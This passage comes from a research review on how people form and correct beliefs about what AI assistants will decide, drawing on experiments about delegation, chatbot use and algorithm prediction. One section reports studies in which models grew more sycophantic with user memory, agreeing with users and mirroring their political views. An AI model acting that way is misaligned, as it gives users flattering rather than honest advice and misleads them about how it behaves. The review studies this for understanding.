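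Luck may explain some of the wrong choices that remained. Participants gave Morgan about 14 of the 30 easy problems and gave people the other 16. With samples that small, even someone with no preconceptions would see the AI do better than people nearly a quarter of the time. Choosing wrong also lost participants only 1.2 correct answers out of 20. The 34 percent therefore includes some people who had drawn a misleading sample, so it doesn't measure how many hold a belief that no evidence could change.

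Luck is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both saw the same AI. The result still calls for caution, because the figures come from a second sample of 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-use with the black box, but the share making the best choice didn't rise, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. The researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" before testing the second sample.

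In the preregistration *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) predicted that the black-box label would have less effect on people who already knew AI well, reasoning that experience makes their mental model more robust. Robust here means hard to change, whether or not the mental model is correct. The beliefs in the Morgan group give this hypothesis little support, since they changed a lot in 15 minutes.

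### Users who leave

Sixty compulsory decisions keep evidence coming. In ordinary life, people who dislike an answer can close the window.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions from a library of answers that people have checked. It sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a sound answer to a different one. A parent who asked for the best car seat might learn where to install one, or get advice on baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

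The researchers showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with a chatbot. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw understandable mistakes in those last two answers, and the other half saw bizarre ones. Confidence in the chatbot fell in both groups, but the drop was 80 percent larger after the bizarre mistakes. Participants then chose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen bizarre ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used it.

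Those last percentages amount to about fifteen and six people, so the effect on real use is uncertain. The two kinds of mistake may also not have been perfectly matched. The researchers chose pairs that other parents had rated about equally useless, but in at least four of the five pairs the bizarre answer was rated slightly less useful. The effect on people's choice of link remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

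Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so the parents who left were probably too pessimistic. They will stay that way even if they aren't stubborn, because they no longer see the good answers that would change their minds.

### When use makes a false belief stronger

People who keep using a system can also become more wrong about it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy". People expected a chatbot to save 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 7. On the easier versions, using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than working without it, mainly because people had to write or paste a request and then read the reply.

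In their third study, with 592 Americans, the researchers tested whether experience corrects this. They assigned some participants to do two tasks with the chatbot and others to do them alone. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who started with the chatbot used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But participants who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer.

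A fifth group first filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing tasks. They later used the chatbot about as often as the people who had worked alone, so the gap seems to come from AI use raising later use rather than from solo work discouraging it.

Two tasks are hardly long experience, and the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards. They accept that people may just have carried on as they had begun. The shift in belief is harder to interpret, because participants were asked about speed after the final tasks. Someone who had just used a chatbot to add two numbers may have wanted to justify it. Most people in both groups still tended to think that working alone was faster.

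People can time a task they do with the chatbot, but they don't see how long the same task would have taken without it. They know that they got an answer with little effort. If two rounds of use can strengthen a false belief about time, as in this study, there is no reason to expect use alone to correct beliefs about risk or generosity, which are harder to measure.

### What is different about preferences

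If the 60 tasks had been savings plans instead of maths problems, the screen could have shown only the assistant's plan, because preferences have no answer key. Few participants would have tried to predict that plan, and participants who chose to draw up their own wouldn't have seen it at all.

The rule about ability has a counterpart here. People describe one another as bold or timid, and may assume that an assistant also has a single level of boldness. Fish and colleagues' comparison of lotteries and advice suggests that this is often false. Take an assistant that recommends the bolder course for 70 percent of career questions and 20 percent of money questions, and a user who asks nine career questions for every question about money. The user sees boldness in

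0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%

of the answers. If they believe in a single level of boldness, they will expect it in 65 percent of money questions too, an error of 45 points. Another thousand questions in the same proportions would only make them surer. If they had asked about careers and money equally often, they would have arrived at 45 percent, so their picture of the assistant depends partly on what they happened to ask.

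People delegate more to an assistant they believe in, so their beliefs partly determine what evidence they get. This didn't limit what participants saw in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, because they were shown the assistant's answer whether or not they delegated. Outside the laboratory, someone who doesn't delegate a decision usually never learns what the assistant would have chosen.

A small example shows how much harm that can do. An assistant takes the bold option 30 percent of the time. Each of a hundred users starts out expecting 45 percent, with only as much confidence as two observed choices would give. They update perfectly by Bayes' rule, but stop delegating once they expect the assistant to choose the bold option at least half of the time.

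If the first choice is bold, the user's estimate rises to (0.9 + 1)/3, or 63 percent, and they stop. That happens to 30 of the hundred. For the others, the estimate falls to 30 percent, which is the true rate, but some of them later see a run of bold choices and stop too. In the long run, about 43 of the hundred stop. They all believe that the assistant is bold more than half the time, and they never see the choices that would correct this. The other 57 end up with estimates close to the true rate.

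In this example, the only lasting errors are overestimates of the assistant's boldness. Users who overestimate its caution keep delegating and discover their mistake, but users who overestimate its boldness stop delegating and so don't find out. If the assistant were too cautious for its users' taste, the lasting errors would be overestimates of its caution.

He and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between heavy and light users. If selective feedback of this kind were the main reason people mispredict models, heavy users should be more accurate, because they would have stayed and become well informed while disappointed users left. The result fits better with feedback that is missing for all users.

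### Learning about one point on a line

Even a user who keeps delegating and considers every possibility may not learn how the assistant decides. Suppose someone always gives an assistant about 100 dollars to invest and sees it put 12 at risk. The assistant might be staking 12 dollars whatever the sum, or 12 percent of it. Both rules fit every choice the user has seen, but with 1,000 dollars the assistant would stake 12 dollars under the first rule and 120 under the second.

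Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, analyse this problem in general. Their decision maker chooses x, observes

y = α + βx + noise

and tries to learn α (alpha), the fixed part, and β (beta), the slope. For the investor, x is the sum handed over and y is the stake. How precisely anyone can know the slope depends on how much x has varied, which one can measure by adding up the squared distances of each x from the average. Fifty investments of exactly 100 dollars add nothing to that total. One of 50 and one of 150 add 5,000.

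In Kaji and colleagues' leading example, a firm learning how strongly sales respond to advertising adjusts its advertising budget as its beliefs change. As the beliefs settle, so does the budget, and once the budget stops changing, the firm learns nothing more about the strength of the response. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a decision maker will almost certainly never learn the true strength, although it reasons perfectly and never ruled the truth out. If two firms start with identical beliefs, one can end up permanently overconfident and the other permanently underconfident because their early results differed.

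The proof covers decision makers who do whatever looks best at the moment, so it doesn't apply to a curious user who once hands over 1,000 dollars just to see what happens. But most people don't use an assistant that way. They settle on a few jobs it does acceptably and keep giving it those, so over years of use they may learn a great deal about a narrow range of decisions.

Curiosity would be less help to someone with a misspecified belief. Esponda and Pouzo point out that such beliefs can stay wrong even if the person keeps experimenting. The investor who varies the sums will eventually work out the slope, but a user who believes the model has a single level of boldness will still average its boldness about careers with its boldness about money, however many different questions they ask.

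### Assistants that agree with their users

So far, we have assumed that the assistant behaves the same way for everyone. Real assistants increasingly don't, because they can draw on long conversations and stored notes about their users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how this context affects sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement with a user or excessive reflection of the user's views.

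The researchers had 38 American students use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they liked over two weeks, and each student asked it about 90 questions. Several models then gave personal advice with and without information from those conversations, and another model judged whether the advice agreed with the person asking or suggested that they had done something wrong. With a short profile of the user in memory, agreement rose by 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. For GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, neither the profile nor the conversations made a significant difference.

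Some of the change did not depend on who the user was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable, by 9 and 15 percent, after artificial conversations that involved none of the participants. A newcomer and a long-time user of the same product may therefore be trying to predict different behavior.

The pattern was more selective for political views. Students rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own perspective. Explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Students rated Claude Sonnet 4's understanding of their views as at least somewhat accurate in 45 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71 percent.

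Self-projection can therefore become partly accurate with use, if the assistant has correctly inferred what the user is like. This could not have happened in the study by He and colleagues, because the chatbot that participants were predicting had never interacted with them.

It can also mislead, because users often reveal what they want before the assistant answers. Suppose an assistant left to itself recommends the bold option 30 percent of the time, but goes along with a stated preference 80 percent of the time. Two users each say which way they are leaning in nine out of ten questions. The first always leans towards the bold option and sees the assistant recommend it in

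0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

of cases. The second always leans towards caution and sees a bold recommendation in only 21 percent. Both have counted correctly, and each has good reason to think that the assistant shares their attitude to risk. Then each lets it decide something without saying what they would prefer. If it has no memory of them, it takes the bold option 30 percent of the time for both. The cautious user is hardly surprised, and the bold one is wrong by 45 points.

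These users are easier to excuse than the students who kept projecting after Krueger and Clement had shown them the true answers, because the evidence they have seen supports their view. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't help. These users have learned how the assistant responds when they tell it what they want, which is useful but isn't what they need to know when they delegate.

It is unclear how often this happens. Jain and colleagues measured advice about personal conflicts and explanations of politics, not wagers or gifts, so a model that avoids blaming its user might still stake 12 tokens regardless of what that user would have staked. Their participants were a small group of students who had agreed to be studied. The result for GPT-5.1 also suggests that developers can reduce a model's tendency to agree with its user, at least in personal advice. If they did, a user accustomed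 to an assistant that took their side would have to learn its habits again.

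## What kinds of experience make a model more predictable?

People can use an assistant for years and still be wrong about it, but sometimes they need only a few minutes to work out what a complicated system will do. To find out what makes the difference, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people in the United States to predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts.

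Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked from highest to lowest, but wasn't told the ranking rule. After studying the feed for at least a minute, participants guessed which post the algorithm would rank higher in each of ten pairs of new posts, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They then judged thirty more pairs without feedback, earning ten cents for each correct answer beyond fifteen, the average score from random guessing.

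Participants only had to predict which post the algorithm would put first, not judge whether it was right. This task is closer to predicting a decision tendency than those in most experiments on trust in machines.

### Rules that people can find

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm only if its rule meets three conditions. The rule has to rest on an idea that comes readily to mind. It has to amount to a single idea. And the person and the algorithm have to agree, in most cases, on how that idea applies. These are some of the rules they tested:

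| Posts the algorithm ranked highest | Condition the rule fails |
|---|---|
| Most likes | None |
| Best written, as rated by GPT-4o | None |
| Most commas, as a share of all punctuation | Familiar idea |
| Highest value of (likes − 20 × retweets) / views | Single idea |
| Most likes, after random errors in the counts | Agreement |

Participants were right 85 percent of the time about the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time about the other twenty. Accuracy was at least 80 percent for each of the five and at most 62 percent for each of the others. Meeting only two conditions helped very little. The study's regression implies that a typical participant would be right between 52 and 58 percent of the time with any two conditions met, and about 89 percent of the time with all three.

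An algorithm's internal complexity hardly affected how well people could predict it. People were good at predicting an algorithm that rated writing quality, which takes an enormous neural network, but did little better than guessing with one that counted commas, which takes a few lines of code.

Participants also described in their own words how they thought their algorithm worked. Those whose description completely matched the real rule got 97.5 percent of the pairs right, so the hard part was finding the rule rather than applying it. Of the 133 people who gave a closely matching description, 125 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. The paper reports this as 61 percent of the people with those algorithms, compared with less than 1 percent of the rest. With about fifty people per algorithm, 125 would be closer to half, but either share is far above 1 percent.

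People who didn't find the rule mostly fell back on what they already believed about social media. When an algorithm ignored likes, views and other measures of engagement, 44 percent of participants thought it used them. Even with immediate feedback on the exact question, some people patched a wrong theory instead of dropping it. More than fifty described adding features after a practice question had proved their theory wrong, and they usually ended up with a list, such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump, without saying how the items combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove because some mixture of the items will fit almost any ranking.

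A wrong theory can also produce accurate predictions. One participant got 87 percent right by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm she was predicting used only likes, retweets and views. In this collection, shorter posts happened to rank higher under that formula. She would have had no warning if the next collection lacked this pattern, and neither would a chatbot user whose predictions come true for the wrong reason.

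One experiment can't establish the strict version of the theory, that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions. The researchers decided which rules met which conditions, and some of the rules that failed them were contrived. They also made the task fairly easy by pairing posts from the top eighth of the ranking with posts from the bottom eighth, and the rules never changed. Everyone had the ten practice questions, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed.

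### Would an attitude to risk qualify?

Participants in that experiment did not predict a chatbot's decisions, so applying the three conditions to such decisions is an inference. Some tendencies look easy to learn by this standard. A model that always splits money equally follows a familiar rule with an unambiguous result. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly copies its opponent's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, and users should also be able to learn this in a few rounds.

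Risk-taking looks much harder to learn to predict. Users know what caution is, although someone reading a savings plan for other reasons may not think of it. But many models don't have one general level of caution for users to learn. Fish and colleagues found that a model's choices between lotteries didn't predict how risky its advice was. People and models may also disagree about which option is riskier. When someone wants to leave a secure job that is making them ill, for example, staying and leaving both carry risk. Even the AI judge in Fish and colleagues' study often disagreed with people about which advice was riskier.

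A narrower rule such as "cautious with money" might do better than "cautious" because it is easier to check. It would still have misled users of GPT-4o, which was more cautious than people in one wager and bolder in the other. An investor might explain both choices with a single idea, that GPT-4o stakes more when the expected return is higher, but most other people would need several ideas to say the same thing. Popowski and colleagues similarly argue that a constitutional lawyer can treat a set of criteria from hate-speech law as a single concept, while other people see only a list of separate criteria. If this also applies to chatbots, learning a little economics might help people predict GPT-4o's wagers more than another year of using it would.

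### Telling people what to expect

If people are unlikely to discover a rule, someone could tell them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90 percent accurate. A third had the same help and also saw a short note whenever an item was of a type on which the AI did much worse.

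The notes could improve accuracy because people corrected the AI where it was weak and relied on it more for items without a warning. The benefit varied, because a warning that the AI confuses two kinds of bird is useful only to someone who can tell them apart. The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

The note appeared on the screen next to the item, so participants didn't have to learn or remember anything. The experiment shows that people can use a description of an AI's behaviour, but not that they absorb it. It also concerned mistakes rather than decision tendencies. A similar note about a tendency might read "stakes about an eighth of the money at poor odds and three-fifths at better ones", and it would have given He and colleagues' participants the information they lacked. Somebody would have to measure the tendency first, and users could safely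 rely on the note only for decisions like the ones measured.

Developers can also make the model's behaviour simpler. Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Bansal and colleagues that people worked best with an AI whose errors were easy to define and didn't vary at random, which fits the later result on feeds. Cabrera and colleagues also point out that an update can violate users' expectations and so cause new failures, and they suggest issuing a revised description with each new version. For a chatbot whose behaviour changes several times a year, such a description might be more useful now than it was in 2023.

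*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about a system with trying it out. The 60 participants, nearly all keen video gamers, flew a simulated aircraft and searched for targets alongside a second aircraft that followed fixed rules. One group first read a six-page description of those rules, another had a practice round with the second aircraft, and a third had no preparation. Everyone then flew four rounds of four minutes each with the second aircraft and answered three questions about what it would do. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

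| Preparation | Which target will it choose? | Will it make a detour? | Will it favour a busier area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Description | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| Practice | 47 | 90 | 47 |

With about twenty people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The scores were also low. After sixteen minutes of flying with the aircraft, the unprepared group did no better than guessing on the first question, which had two possible answers. The aircraft went for the nearest target by default, but the question also offered a more distant cluster, which a sensible person might well prefer. Some participants may have expected the aircraft to choose as they would have, although the study didn't test that.

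Practice seems to have taught people what they could see in every round, such as the route the aircraft took. The aircraft's choice of target was harder to learn by watching, presumably because an observer learns something only when the nearest target and the most attractive one are different. Most people who had read the description still got the question about favouring a busier area wrong, even though the description gave the exact formula. Most participants said the formulas were too complex to use while flying.

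Practice made people more willing to let the aircraft set its own priorities. Six people in the other two groups said they avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during the main rounds, so they gave up the chance to see how it worked, much like a user who never delegates a decision.

Users can easily ask a model to explain its answers, but the explanations may not help them much in predicting what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy by only about two percentage points. On some kinds of question, accuracy didn't improve at all. A user who asks an assistant why it chose the cautious option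 may therefore become more confident about predicting its next choice without becoming much more accurate.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) also found that seeing typical outputs didn't give participants an accurate picture of a chatbot's behaviour. Their predictions from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it, were far off. They became better calibrated when they could see a display of the activity inside the model during the conversation, but ordinary chatbot users don't have such a display.

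### Does less human-like language help?

If people expect a chatbot to make human choices because it seems human, describing it in more mechanical terms might correct that expectation. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a version of this idea with 815 Americans, 718 of whom read articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the other half replaced with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether humans could lose control of it.

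The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that a treatment has no effect. On twelve of the thirteen measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and on the other they were inconclusive.

The remaining 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe from AI and became much more negative about its effect on society. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. So a single reading session can change opinions, but the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" apparently doesn't change them much. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of such language might still have a cumulative effect.

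Dreyfuss and Raux's plain "black box" did reduce over-use of an AI, but they changed how the system people were using was presented, whereas Hou and colleagues changed how articles described AI in general. A chatbot's manner does seem to affect how people see it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied it across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. People trusted chatbots more and found them more human when they were warmer or better at showing that they understood the user's feelings. People also trusted more competent chatbots more, but didn't find them more human.

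None of these studies asked people to predict what a model would choose. People might well project less onto a colder chatbot, but they would still have to learn what it actually chooses.

### Testing an assistant on purpose

Some people deliberately test a model instead of waiting for informative cases to come up. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) watched 21 club players play a form of chess where one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. On each turn, the player decided which job to give the AI. Some players tested it on turns where the right move was obvious, then used the result to decide how much to leave to it later. One, for example, let it name the piece "to see if it knows" to rescue a threatened piece.

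This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers didn't measure whether the players who tested the AI predicted it any better. The players also interpreted the same kind of behaviour differently. One changed strategy after an early move cost a knight. Two came to believe that the AI was playing badly on purpose. Another couldn't judge its moves but kept relying on it because they thought it might be seeing further ahead. The AI was actually a chess engine trained to imitate human players of intermediate strength, including their mistakes.

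A chess player can test a model's competence with an obvious move because the player already knows the answer. A question of taste has no obvious answer, so a useful test has to distinguish between two rules the model might be following. Suppose a user has seen GPT-4o stake 12 dollars out of 100 at poor odds. It might stake little on every investment, or it might respond strongly to the odds. Asking once more with better odds would nearly settle this, because a model that always stakes little would still do so, while GPT-4o would stake more than half. Repeating the original question fifty times wouldn't settle it, because both rules predict a small stake at poor odds.

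Such tests take a chatbot user almost no effort. Because answers vary, it makes sense to ask each question several times, preferably in new conversations and without hinting at the preferred answer, since some assistants go along with what the user seems to want. But a user has to suspect that there are two possible rules before thinking of a question that distinguishes them, and someone who assumes the model is timid has no reason to ask one.

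### Forecasting, checking and trying again

A teacher who knows the rule can choose those questions for the learner. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, built software that does this for a simulated robot delivering packages on a grid. The robot loses one point for every move and three for mud, so it will make a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, but not a detour of four. Someone shown both choices can infer that mud is at least as bad as two extra moves but no worse than four.

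The weight the robot gives to mud is a decision tendency because it is a preference, much like a player's γ in the dictator game. Participants knew which features of the grid affected the robot's choices, but not how much each one did. The researchers disguised mud and the other objects as coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on their own feelings about mud.

The analysis covered 204 people in three groups. The first group only watched examples. The second also had to predict the robot's route occasionally and saw the right answer after a mistake. The third group got the same corrections, but after a mistake they also saw a new example that addressed it and took more tests until they got one right. The combined number of examples and tests was about the same for each group. Everyone then predicted the robot's routes on grids they hadn't seen.

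Each prediction was scored by its regret, the number of points by which the predicted route was worse than the robot's best one. Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched, 0.29 for those who got corrections and 0.24 for those who also got further examples and tests. The 43 percent difference between the first and last groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that got only corrections didn't differ reliably from either of the others, so it's unclear how much corrections help on their own. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks that people learned.

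The groups rated their understanding of the robot similarly, even though some had learned more. This is another reason to measure users' knowledge with forecasts rather than self-ratings.

The robot was an ideal subject because it never acted at random and made the same trade-offs on every grid. The software also estimated what learners believed and chose examples to correct their mistakes. Chatbot users don't get this help, and even with it, they would find it harder to learn to predict a model whose caution about money is a poor guide to its caution about careers.

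A search of the preprint site arXiv found no experiment in which people predicted a chatbot's choices on matters of preference, saw what it had chosen and tried again. The ten practice questions about social media feeds come closest. Some of the feed algorithms used GPT-4o to score posts, but they applied a fixed rule to the scores. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual test of whether people can predict an AI, in which they see some examples with the AI's answers and then predict its answers to new ones. The test doesn't require correcting people between predictions, and *ConSim* used a language model in place of people.

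In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each participant played six rounds of a game with each of five chatbots instructed to show different personality traits, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. People behaved differently with different chatbots, so they were responding to something about them. But the study had language models predict what the people would do, rather than having people predict what the chatbots would do.

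The missing experiment would be simple to run with the tasks that He and colleagues used. One group would forecast each choice before seeing it, and another would see the same choices without forecasting, which is closer to ordinary use. If both groups improved equally, seeing the choices would be enough, and the problem with everyday experience would be that people see too few of them. If only the forecasters improved, even a user who saw hundreds of a model's choices might learn little without guessing each one first. The final test would need to include new kinds of decision as well as new amounts of money, because someone who has memorised that the model stakes 12 tokens hasn't necessarily learned how it decides.
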